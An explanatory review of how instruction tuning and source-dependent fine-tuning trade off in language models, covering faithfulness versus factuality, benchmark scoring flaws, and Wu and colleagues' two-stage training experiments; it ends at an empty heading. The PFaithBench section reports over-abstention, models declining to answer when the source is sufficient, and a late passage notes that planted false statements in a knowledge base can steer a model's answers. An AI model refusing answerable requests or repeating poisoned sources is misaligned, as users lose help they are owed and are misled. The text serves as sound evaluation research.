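# Instruction following and faithfulness to sources when language models are fine-tuned on datasets with different objectives

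## Instruction tuning and the demand to stick to a source

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, which may not be what the user asked for, so developers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses, and it turns a base model into an assistant.

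People use instruction-tuned assistants for two different jobs. Some requests are open, such as writing a poem, explaining the tides or planning a week of meals. Others come with a text and require, explicitly or implicitly, that the answer stay within it, as when a lawyer wants a contract summarised or a search tool gives the model five retrieved passages and a question. This text is the source, which many papers call the context. A response is faithful when the source supports everything the response says. (Some researchers also use "faithfulness" for the match between a model's stated reasoning and its real reasoning, which is a separate subject.) In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on data for one job and then the other to test whether training for one damages the other.

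### What the training loss rewards

In supervised fine-tuning the developer presents a request together with a response and adjusts the model's weights so that the response becomes more probable. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, for a request *i* and a response *r* as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,r)} \sum_{t_k \in r} \log P_\theta(t_k \mid i, t_{<k})$$

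Here θ is the model's weights, t_k is the k-th token of the response, and the expectation is an average over the training examples. If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they contribute about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss. The third token, which the model rated unlikely, therefore has most of the influence on how training changes the model.

When the example includes a source *c*, the loss becomes

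$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,c,r)} \sum_{t_k \in r} \log P_\theta(t_k \mid i, c, t_{<k})$$

The source is now one of the conditions, to the right of the bar, but the sum still includes only the response tokens. The model therefore learns to produce the response given the source, not to reproduce the source.

Neither formula has a term for whether the source supports the response. The loss falls when the model gives high probability to the tokens of the training response. Reading the source closely lowers the loss when the response restates the source, but only recall or guesswork can lower it where the response contains something the source lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this point about summarisation models in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Their dataset, XSum, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions that journalists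 wrote for them. Those introductions often contain true information that the rest of the article omits, so a model that fits the pairs well has learned, among other things, to add information that is not in the source.

When a model adds something that is not in the source, it draws on stored knowledge, which is whatever it can recall from its weights without a source (papers call this parametric knowledge). A model given a source can use either one, and because the two usually agree, the answer alone seldom shows which it used. Researchers therefore write prompts in which the two disagree, called knowledge conflicts, and measure how often the model gives the source's answer, called context reliance. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used probabilities to make the same distinction. For each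 entity (a name, date or number) in a summary, they computed a prior probability from the rest of the summary alone and a posterior probability from the rest of the summary plus the source. They assumed that the source adds no evidence for a wrong entity, so its two probabilities stay close together.

### Two kinds of training data

Instruction-following data consists of open requests, mostly without a source. Wu and colleagues assembled theirs from four public collections (Dolly-15K, ShareGPT, Self-Instruct and OASST-1). A typical request, from the Alpaca collection they kept for testing, is to construct a sentence that describes a baby duck. A good answer mentions down, webbed feet or waddling, but the prompt includes none of these details, so the model has to draw on its weights.

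Source-dependent data consists of examples whose answers must come from a supplied text. One example, in the format of the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, gives five passages about finance and asks for the name of a bond that the issuer may pay off before its maturity date. The model has to answer with a span of text from the passages, which contain the answer, "callable bond". The model might have learned the term already, but it can do the task without having learned it.

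The two kinds of data also differ greatly in the length of their responses, as the averages that Wu and colleagues report for their training sets make plain:

| Training data | Task | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four instruction collections | Open requests | 257,307 | 305 |
| Natural Questions | Extract a short answer from passages | 69,639 | 6 |
| MS MARCO | Answer from passages in full sentences | 153,725 | 23 |
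| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news article | 287,113 | 76 |

An average response in the instruction collections is about fifty times as long as a Natural Questions answer and four times as long as a news summary. Moving a model from one kind of data to the other changes whether a source is provided, how long the response should be, and where its content has to come from, all at once. Any explanation of a change in behaviour has to separate the effects of these differences.

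This experiment also separates examples with a source from those without one more cleanly than developers usually do. Wu and colleagues removed examples that came with a source, such as Dolly's summarisation tasks, from their instruction collections. Developers more often keep both kinds, as Lee and colleagues point out, and few have looked at what each contributes.

The demand to stick to a source is itself an instruction. Wu and colleagues put the sentence "Do not include new information beyond the given passages" into every source-dependent prompt so that following instructions and staying faithful would require the same behaviour. The test prompt in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) is stricter. It tells the model to answer only from the supplied text and, if the text is insufficient, to reply that it does not know. Under prompts like these, a model that followed every instruction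 perfectly would also be faithful, so the two qualities cannot conflict in principle. If they conflict in practice, the cause must be what the model learns from its training examples, the model's limits, or how graders score the answers.

### A summary that is true and unfaithful

Take an invented news item about a real bridge:

> Engineers closed the Forth Bridge for two hours on Tuesday after a train driver reported a loose panel. They found no damage, and trains between Edinburgh and Fife were running again by noon.

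A user asks for a short summary. One model writes:

> The Forth Bridge closed for two hours on Tuesday after a driver reported a loose panel, but engineers found no damage.

Another writes:

> The Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, closed for two hours on Tuesday after a train driver reported a loose panel. Engineers found no damage, and trains were running again by noon.

The bridge did open in 1890, but the passage does not mention it. If the item is accurate, the longer summary is entirely true but still unfaithful, because the source does not support one of its claims.

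Factuality is the quality that the longer summary keeps: a response is factual when it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both properties formally. They break an answer into individual claims and compare each with a reference text *R*. Let U be the set of claims for which R gives insufficient evidence, K the set of claims that R contradicts, and W the set of specific claims (a date, a name, a number) that are false. The two criteria then come to this:

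$$\text{unfaithful} \iff U \neq \varnothing$$

$$\text{not factual} \iff K \cup W \neq \varnothing$$

An answer thus fails on faithfulness if any claim lacks support. It fails on factuality only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is false. With the news item as R, the claim about 1890 belongs to U but to neither K nor W, so adding this true claim violates faithfulness but not factuality. Valjakka and colleagues wrote these definitions for quiz-style benchmarks, whose reference answers are presumed correct, so contradicting the reference counts as a factual error. But a passage that a user pastes into a prompt may be wrong. For such passages, K has to be removed from the factuality criterion, which then depends only on whether the answer's specific claims are true.

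All four combinations of the two properties can then occur:

| The summary | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| States only what the passage states | Yes | Yes |
| Adds that the bridge opened in 1890 | No | Yes |
| Adds that the bridge opened in 1980 | No | No |
| Repeats "opened in 1980" from a passage with that misprint | Yes | No |

A model that silently corrected the misprint to 1890 would be factual but unfaithful, having resolved a knowledge conflict in favour of its stored knowledge. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, gives another example. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is an error against the passage, although it is true.

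The word "hallucination" is used for both kinds of failure, which has caused much confusion. Some papers use it for statements that are false about the world, others for statements that the source does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness and notes that the meaning of "factuality" also varies, since some researchers judge factuality against the source itself. Maynez and colleagues divide unsupported statements into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source ("closed for two days"), and extrinsic ones, which add material that the source lacks, such as the opening date. They call an unsupported statement that happens to be true a factual hallucination.

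Adding the opening date of the Forth Bridge to a summary is unfaithful if the source doesn't give it, even when the date is right. Cao and colleagues argued that such additions can still help. In their study, a summarisation model working from an article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker" wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is useful to a reader who did not know the name. Maynez and colleagues took a similar view, while acknowledging that researchers had reached no consensus. But readers cannot separate the true additions from the false ones without going back to the source or looking elsewhere, and a summary is largely meant to save them that work. Many of the additions in these studies were also false. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample erroneous, and in the later sample of Cao and colleagues about half of the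 added entities were erroneous (421 of 862). Those models are old, and a current model would probably get the bridge's date right, so the addition is less dangerous now. However, a user who has to know what the document contains, such as a lawyer with a contract, still needs a faithful summary.

### What a grader of helpfulness sees

Developers seldom have the staff to read every response, so they commonly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses to open requests from 1 to 10, taking into account helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They scored faithfulness separately, on other tasks. A judge using the same criteria to compare the two bridge summaries may well choose the unfaithful one. The opening date is true and adds detail and a little depth, and the criteria don't include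 whether the source supports it.

A judge that sees only the answer is even less able to detect unfaithfulness, which can take the form of unwarranted caution. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, describes a system that received three passages and a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages did not settle the question. A judge that read only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of prices per square foot.

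Model graders differ in whether they prefer longer text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with no real difference in merit, where one was an expanded version of the other and nearly three times as long. Three judges leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter. All five, however, usually rated a complete answer above a truncated one. The opening date adds content, so even a judge with no preference for length might count it in the longer summary's favour.

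How a response is judged depends partly on the grader's instructions. The grading prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in model judges, allows a model to use its own knowledge unless the answer clearly contradicts the context or the task implies that the answer must rest on it, as in summarisation. Under that rule, the opening date is an error in a summary of the news item but acceptable in a reply to "tell me about this bridge". In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) rank the criteria to decide whether a more relevant but less faithful response is better. Their judge first checks whether a refusal to answer is justified, then compares faithfulness, then completeness if the responses are equally faithful, and finally conciseness. Under this ranking, the shorter bridge summary wins on faithfulness, so completeness is not compared. A developer who selects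 training responses by general helpfulness could end up with a different dataset, and so a different model, from one who uses this ranking.

### What the evidence has to settle

All this gives reasons to expect a trade-off but doesn't prove there is one. A study first has to show that the loss is real. A longer answer makes more claims that could go beyond the source, so a faithfulness score might fall merely because answers have grown. Similarly, a model that has learned to reply in six tokens may score badly on open requests only because its replies are short. Automatic scores can also be wrong, and a change of style can look like a change of substance.

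If the loss survives those checks, possible causes in the data include the absence of a source in most open requests, the length of the responses, training answers that themselves add to their source, and unfamiliar facts, meaning facts the model could not recall before fine-tuning. Training on unfamiliar facts might teach a model to assert things it has no basis for. That would primarily harm factuality, and whether it would also harm faithfulness is a separate question.

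Developers can try to avoid the loss in several ways. The most obvious is data mixing, or training on both kinds of data at once (papers call it multi-task learning). Other remedies change the order of the data, filter or label it, or reward faithfulness directly. A remedy has to be judged on both instruction following and faithfulness, since a model that only copied sentences from its source would be perfectly faithful but of little use for anything else.

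## How instruction following and faithfulness are scored

Researchers usually measure instruction following and faithfulness with separate tests on separate prompts. Each test scores some answers incorrectly, many of them because of their length or format, and fine-tuning changes both.

### Ratings and checkable constraints

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate answers to open requests, and had it write a one- or two-sentence explanation before each rating. They rescaled the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale and averaged them over a sample of 300 requests. Vicuna-7B, an assistant fine-tuned from the base model LLaMA-7B on user conversations, averaged 0.79. The rating combines helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, so readers cannot tell from a lower average whether answers became wrong, irrelevant or merely brief.

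A stricter method uses instructions that a program can check by counting or searching. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, consists of requests with such constraints, for instance a minimum number of words or a word that the response must not contain. The result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but the program checks only form. For example, FACTS Grounding, a benchmark described below, includes a question about which famous economists a document mentions, to be answered in headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. A correctly formatted response would pass the program's check even if it listed economists who appear nowhere in the document.

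A good IFEval score is weak evidence that a model will obey an instruction to stay within its source. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* reports IFEval scores of 76.9 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 73.0 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When the source lacked the answer and the prompt told the model to say so, the larger model answered anyway 49% of the time and the smaller one 23%. But the smaller model was also more likely to refuse when the source did contain the answer (32% against 9%).

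### Matching the answer to a span of the source

When a task asks for a phrase from the source, the simplest test of faithfulness is span coverage. Wu and colleagues normalised the response and the source by putting them in lower case, removing punctuation and articles, and making the spacing around hyphens and slashes consistent. A response then scored 1 if it appeared in the source as a continuous string and 0 if it did not.

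The previous section's question about a bond that the issuer may pay off early shows how this goes wrong. The passages contain the phrases "callable bond" and "maturity date".

| Response | After normalisation | Span coverage | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A callable bond | callable bond | 1 | Yes |
| It is a callable bond. | it is callable bond | 0 | Yes |
| The maturity date | maturity date | 1 | No |

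The full sentence scores 0 because no passage contains those four words in a row. The wrong answer scores 1 because it is copied. Wu and colleagues also reported exact match, which compares the response with a reference answer. Exact match rejects the wrong answer in the last row, but it also rejects the full sentence.

An assistant trained on conversation tends to reply in full sentences, so span coverage can greatly understate its faithfulness. Vicuna-7B averaged 0.10 on the three test sets that Wu and colleagues scored this way, which, taken literally, means that nine in ten of its answers were unfaithful. They attribute part of its improvement after further training to the fact that it did not follow their prompt template beforehand. Format was only part of the problem, though, because when they also checked outputs by hand for paraphrases of the right answer, the most common failure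 they found was a wrong or non-existent span.

Answer format can reverse a result. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models 125 questions along with facts from the database Wikidata. A strict prompt told the models to use only those facts and to begin with "Answer:". A permissive prompt let them add their own knowledge and reply in any form. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if there was none, searched the free text instead. It then computed F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher than the strict one with the free-text search on, but 0.039 lower on the same responses with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, and Canedo concluded that this scorer could not measure the effect of the strict instruction.

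### Checking entailment sentence by sentence

Summaries and full-sentence answers need a test that tolerates rewording. Wu and colleagues used SummaC-ZS, which relies on a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to estimate whether one sentence entails another (that is, whether the second must be true if the first is). The method splits the source into sentences *s* and the response into sentences *a*, then scores every pair. For each response sentence it keeps the best score that any source sentence achieves, and it averages these maxima over the *n* response sentences:

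$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i E(s_i, a_j)$$

Here E is the classifier's entailment score for a pair. The two summaries of the bridge closure from the previous section can serve as a test, with invented but plausible values of E:

| Response sentence | Source sentence 1 (closure) | Source sentence 2 (no damage) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary: closed after a report, but no damage | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
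| Longer summary, first sentence: opened in 1890, closed after a report | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Longer summary, second sentence: no damage, trains running by noon | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The short, faithful summary scores 0.30 because it combines facts from two source sentences, and neither entails it alone. The longer summary scores 0.55, the average of 0.15 and 0.95, even though it contains the unsupported opening date. A real classifier might give the short summary a higher score, but the method compares the summary with only one source sentence at a time, so it can't reliably confirm a claim that needs both.

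Copying avoids this problem because every sentence entails itself, so a response made of sentences lifted from the source scores close to 1 on each. Wu and colleagues give an example from WikiSum, a collection of how-to texts, in which the source explains how to draw a spider's web. After training on source-dependent data, LLaMA-7B produced two sentences, one saying to draw a cross and the next, copied verbatim, saying to draw a spider. This response should score well on entailment, yet it omits the diagonal lines and arcs that make up the web. After further training on instruction-following data, the same model said only that this was a simple tutorial and good drawing practice. Those remarks would probably score low on entailment, though the model failed more by not doing the task than by inventing things. If training makes a model copy less, its entailment score can fall even if it adds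 no false or unsupported claims.

### Sources that contradict stored knowledge

Context reliance measures whether a model uses the source or recalls the answer from training, which the measures above do not distinguish. The experimenter first asks the model a question without a source, then supplies a source that gives a different answer and counts how often the model switches to that answer.

A model's context reliance score depends on which responses are included in the denominator. If a model gives the source's answer in 60 of 100 conflicts, gives its stored answer in 20, and otherwise declines or says something else, its context reliance is 60% of all prompts but 75% of those in which it chose one of the two answers. Checking for stored knowledge first also matters, because a model that knows nothing about a question has no stored answer to give instead of the source's. Canedo gave models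 facts belonging to a different question and allowed them to use their own knowledge. They scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. An experimenter who skips the check may therefore rate a model as faithful to the source when it just didn't know the answer.

FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes sources that lack the answer, sources that contradict each other, and counterfactual sources, which state something false about the world. With a counterfactual source, the expected response is the false answer the source supports. Scores on these items need to be read alongside ordinary reading-comprehension scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested the base model Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 of the counterfactual items, and it gave the expected answer 28.2% of the time. The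 same model averaged only 32.8% on eight ordinary reading-comprehension datasets, so most of its failures on the counterfactual items probably had little to do with the conflict between the source and its stored knowledge.

### Model judges and FACTS Grounding

A model judge can compare a whole response with a whole source, so it can accept a paraphrase or a sentence that joins two facts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such judges. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The prompts exclude creative writing, mathematics and questions that need expert knowledge.

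The judges first decide whether a response adequately addresses the request, and a response that doesn't fails even if it is faithful. In one example, the user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this statement, but the response doesn't explain why revenue fell. The judges then check whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the whole response. The final score averages the verdicts of three judges (in the original version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), because model judges tend to favour their own outputs.

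FACTS Grounding tests both instruction following and faithfulness, but it scores instruction following only as pass or fail, so an adequate answer and an excellent one count the same. A low final score also doesn't show whether the model invented information or evaded the question.

When one unsupported claim fails a response, longer responses are more likely to fail. If each claim has an independent probability *p* of being supported, a response with *n* claims passes with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.98, a response with 5 claims passes 90% of the time, one with 20 claims 67%, and one with 40 claims 45%. An average such as SummaC's does not automatically fall with length, but it can fall if the model keeps writing after it has used up the source, because the additional material has to come from elsewhere. For this reason, Wu and colleagues also compared shorter and longer answers separately.

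The judges themselves make many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge on 402 responses that people had already labelled, and kept the best. Even with those prompts, the judges approved between 32% and 56% of the responses that people had found unsupported:

| Judge | Unsupported responses approved | Supported responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
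| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label 87% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would have done as well, because about 87% of the test responses were supported. Gemini's errors also make the measured differences between models smaller. At its error rates, a model whose responses are fully supported 90% of the time would score about 91%, and one at 60% would score about 79%, so a real gap of 30 points would be measured as 12.

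### PFaithBench and the paired source

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026) introduced PFaithBench, which tests whether a model answers only when its source contains the answer. Each question comes with two nearly identical sources, only one of which contains the answer. If the answerable and unanswerable cases used different questions, a model could do well on one set by always answering and on the other by always declining, so neither result would show whether it distinguishes the two cases.

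The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs. For 1,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For 762 questions about a single passage, they had a language model remove or blur the evidence. The remaining 1,582 pairs use 791 questions twice, once with an accurate source and once with a counterfactual one, and the researchers removed the evidence from each to make its partner. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and discarded more than a fifth of them. A model judge then labels each response as correct, wrong or "I don't know", and the measures follow from those labels:

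| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over-answering | Any answer, right or wrong, when the source is insufficient |
| Over-abstention | "I don't know" when the source is sufficient |
| Leakage | The correct answer when the source is insufficient |
| Decision accuracy | Pairs in which the model answers from the sufficient source and abstains on the other |
| Strict accuracy | The same pairs, but only if the answer is also correct |

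The pairing changes how the models rank. The test covered 39 open models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning gave the most correct answers when the source was sufficient (81.4%), but it also answered 56.6% of the time when the source was insufficient, so its strict accuracy was only 33.8%. Without reasoning, it gave slightly fewer correct answers (78.5%) but reached a strict accuracy of 55.2%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning had the highest strict accuracy, 64.4%. Of the 39 models, 35 over-answered substantially more than they over-abstained.

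The counterfactual pairs reuse the same questions, so they also clearly measure how much a model relies on its context. Qwen3.5-9B answered 87.1% correctly from accurate sources and 52.3% from counterfactual ones, while its rate of abstaining on the insufficient versions hardly changed. Leakage is a less certain measure of stored knowledge because some questions require comparing two things, and a guess between two candidates is right half the time. PFaithBench also tests only question answering, so it covers one part of faithfulness and leaves out long responses and open-ended requests.

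### Whether repeating a false source is a virtue

FaithEval and PFaithBench both reward a model for giving a false answer if the source gives it. Rentschler and Roberts built the same standard into a training reward, which is based on whether the context supports the answer "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Jacovi and colleagues likewise require the model to leave out its own knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. The case for this standard is that the user chose the source and may know more than the model does. A model's stored knowledge can be outdated or wrong, so a model that overrides the source whenever the two differ will sometimes replace a true statement with a false one, and the user can't easily tell when this has happened.

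Other researchers want the model to trust a source only when the source deserves it, which Canedo reports as "situated faithfulness". A source may contain mistakes or deliberately planted false statements. Canedo argues that anyone who can write to a system's knowledge base can steer its answers without putting anything suspicious in the prompt, and that the models tested did not warn that the facts they received were wrong. That evidence is indirect, since the wrong facts in the experiment came from unrelated questions and not from an attacker. But the risk exists regardless of the experiment, because a model that scored perfectly on counterfactual tests would repeat whatever a poisoned source contained.

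Much of the disagreement disappears once the request is clear. For example, a newspaper article might misprint the opening year of the Forth Bridge as 1980 instead of 1890. If a user asks what year the article gives, 1980 is the right answer. If the user wants to know when the bridge opened and a search tool retrieved that article, repeating 1980 misleads them. The best reply is then probably to report the article's date and add that it appears to be wrong. Under the rules of FACTS Grounding, however, a response that corrects the year to 1890 fails, because even one claim that the document doesn't support is enough to fail a response.

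Counterfactual tests are still useful for studying the effects of fine-tuning because they measure whether a model can follow a source that contradicts its own knowledge when told to. A model that has lost this ability will also fail when the source is right and its own knowledge is out of date. But a high score doesn't mean the model should always follow the source, since that depends on the request.

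### What current scores can and cannot show

FACTS Grounding has had two sets of scores. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives 83.6% as the leading early result, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The benchmark's developers later replaced the judges, so scores from the second version are not comparable with that figure. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published second-version results for 15 proprietary models in December 2025, together with scores on a separate test of factual questions that the models had to answer from stored knowledge. These are some of them, in per cent:

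| Model | Grounding | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Models that recalled more facts were not consistently better at grounding, which means sticking to the document. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored about five points lower on grounding, a gap larger than the margins of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled little more than half as much as o3 but scored nearly twice as high on grounding. Google researchers built the benchmark and Google models hold three of the top four places, so an independent replication would be welcome.

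Such a table can't isolate the effects of instruction tuning. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, for example, but the table can't show whether this is because OpenAI tuned the newer model to be more conversational and less faithful to its sources. The two models may also differ in their original training text, other fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning and usual answer length. The lower score could also come from responses that the judges disqualified for not meeting the request. PFaithBench has the same limitation. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* suggests that models over-answer because reinforcement learning often treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but offers this only as a possible reason.

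The leaderboard scores only finished models, not the base models they were built from. To show that instruction tuning caused an error, an experimenter has to start from one set of weights, change only the training data, and give both versions the same test.

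## Training on one kind of data and then on the other

Wu and colleagues took a model trained on one kind of data, scored it for instruction following and faithfulness, then trained it further on the other kind and scored it again. They did this in both orders. The work dates from summer 2023, and they presented it at EMNLP in November 2024. It appears to be the first direct demonstration that each kind of training can undo some of what the model learned from the other.

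### Two stages in each order

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, on source-dependent data and then on instruction-following data. In the other, they trained Vicuna-7B only on source-dependent data because it was already a conversational assistant. Each experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so differences in size or original training text can't explain a change in the scores.

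The source-dependent training data came from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and CNN/Daily Mail. Wu and colleagues used three more datasets only for testing: BioASQ (biomedical questions), SearchQA (quiz clues with search results) and WikiSum. In the question-answering sets, at least one passage mentioned the reference answer, so there were no cases where a model had to either invent an answer or decline to give one.

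The instruction-following data contained no examples with a source, so the model got no practice at answering from one during this stage. Including some summarisation in the instruction data would probably reduce the loss of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues also dropped ShareGPT responses of ten words or fewer, and kept OASST-1 examples only if at least two people had rated them and the average rating was above 0.5.

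The prompts for source-dependent tasks were the same in training and testing. Prompts for extractive tasks instructed the model to answer with a specific span of text from the passages. Prompts for abstractive tasks instructed it to write well-formed sentences or a short summary, and allowed paraphrase. Every prompt also contained the sentence forbidding new information.

They trained for at most one pass through the data, having found that up to three passes made little difference. At each stage they kept the version of the model that best predicted held-out examples. They averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. The tests used 1,000 examples from each of the six source-dependent datasets and 100 from each of three sets of open requests.

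### Faithfulness after training on open requests

LLaMA-7B became much better at open requests and much less faithful on the abstractive tasks:

| LLaMA-7B | After source-dependent data | After instruction-following data as well |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following score | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness, abstractive tasks | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Task performance, abstractive tasks | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Faithfulness fell by a third even though the prompt forbade new information. On the extractive tasks, faithfulness and accuracy both fell only a little.

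ROUGE-L measures task performance here by the longest sequence of words that a response shares, in order, with a reference answer. The score barely changed, which suggests that the model still picked out roughly the right content. Faithfulness fell, perhaps because the model added unsupported material around that content, or because it started to reword and combine sentences from the source, which the entailment classifier scores lower than copying. Probably both happened, and only human readers comparing the responses with their sources could tell how much each contributed.

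The average response grew longer during the second stage, which could also explain the loss of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues therefore separately scored responses no longer than the reference answer and responses more than 100 tokens longer than it. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, though further in the longer one, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

The check still leaves some doubt about the short responses. Responses count as short relative to the reference, and WikiSum's references average 140 tokens, so a short response can still run to several sentences, with room for additions. Because responses are sorted by length after the model has written them, the short group may also contain different prompts before and after training. Some short responses score badly without inventing much, as the retrained model's remarks about the spider's web tutorial probably did.

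### Instruction following after source-dependent training

Vicuna-7B changed in the opposite way. The table gives its faithfulness on each source-dependent test set and, in the last row, its instruction-following score:

| Test set | Vicuna-7B | After source-dependent data |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| SearchQA (testing only) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| BioASQ (testing only) | 0.02 | 0.93 |
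| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| MS MARCO | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| WikiSum (testing only) | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Open requests (instruction following) | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The gains were as large on datasets the model had not trained on, so it had learned something more general than patterns specific to three datasets. It is less clear how much of the improvement was in faithfulness. On the three extractive sets, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.92, but the low starting score partly reflects Vicuna's answer format. The rise from 0.43 to 0.82 on the abstractive sets is better evidence because the entailment test accepts full sentences.

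The answer format can't explain the fall on open requests, because GPT-4 rated the whole response. The score dropped from 0.79 to 0.49, a loss of 38%, or roughly from 8 to 5 on the original ten-point scale. For example, when asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, Vicuna first mentioned its down, its round body, its webbed feet and the way it waddles after its mother. After source-dependent training, it replied that a baby duck is a young duck without its full adult plumage. The reply is correct, but it reads like a dictionary definition and describes very little.

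It is also shorter, and the judge's criteria included depth and level of detail. To see how much of the loss came from brevity, Wu and colleagues drew a random sample of Alpaca requests (200 according to their text, 1,000 according to a figure caption) and compared the whole sample with the requests where response length had barely changed. They describe the limit as ten extra tokens, but presumably also applied it to responses that had become shorter, since those were the concern. The instruction-following score fell by 36.8% in the whole sample and by 22.0% where lengths were similar.

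So about three-fifths of the loss remained on requests where response length hardly changed. But source-dependent training makes responses short, so these are mostly requests that Vicuna had already answered briefly, such as the one about the duck. The 22.0% is therefore weak evidence about requests for an essay or a week of meal plans.

It is also unclear whether a fair comparison should remove the effect of length. If a user asks for a letter and receives one sentence, the brevity is a failure to follow the instruction. Length matters for faithfulness too, because a user who receives a long summary with three unsupported claims has to deal with all three, even if a shorter summary would have had fewer. Matching lengths helps explain how the damage arises, but the unmatched figures are closer to what users would experience.

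### Forgetting as an explanation

Wu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data have conflicting objectives, but forgetting, a simpler effect of training in sequence, could produce much the same results. The loss in the second stage is an average over the second dataset alone, so it doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at what it learned from the first. Models therefore tend to forget earlier tasks, even ones that don't conflict with the new task.

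The order of training determines what a model forgets. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in turn, starting with classifying what the customer wanted. After all four, the model scored 25.9 on classification, compared with 99.5 for a model trained only on that task. When the order was reversed, the model scored 98.9 on classification, now the last task, but 27.4 on writing chatbot responses, now the first, compared with 42.3 for a model trained only on writing them.

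The 7B models follow a similar pattern. After both stages, LLaMA scored 0.55 for faithfulness on the abstractive tasks. That is closer to the 0.43 that Vicuna scored without any source-dependent training than to LLaMA's own 0.82 before the second stage. In the other order, Vicuna ended at 0.49 on open requests, closer to the 0.30 of LLaMA trained only on source-dependent data than to its original 0.79. The comparison is rough because the two models used different prompt templates and different conversational data. Even so, each model's score moved most of the way towards that of a model trained only on the second kind of data, as forgetting would predict. Wu and colleagues also found that training Vicuna on both kinds of data at once avoided most of the loss, which would be surprising if the two objectives were incompatible.

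Wu and colleagues did not test the source-trained LLaMA after a second stage of unrelated data, such as translation. With that control, they could have subtracted the loss that any second stage causes and found the loss specific to open requests.

Forgetting explains some results less well than others, though. LLaMA's scores on extractive tasks and its overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed, so it had not simply forgotten how to use a source. Its faithfulness fell when it could choose its own words. This pattern supports the view that instruction-following data teaches a way of writing that strays from the source, but faithfulness was measured with an automatic score that also penalises rewording.

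### Short answers without a source

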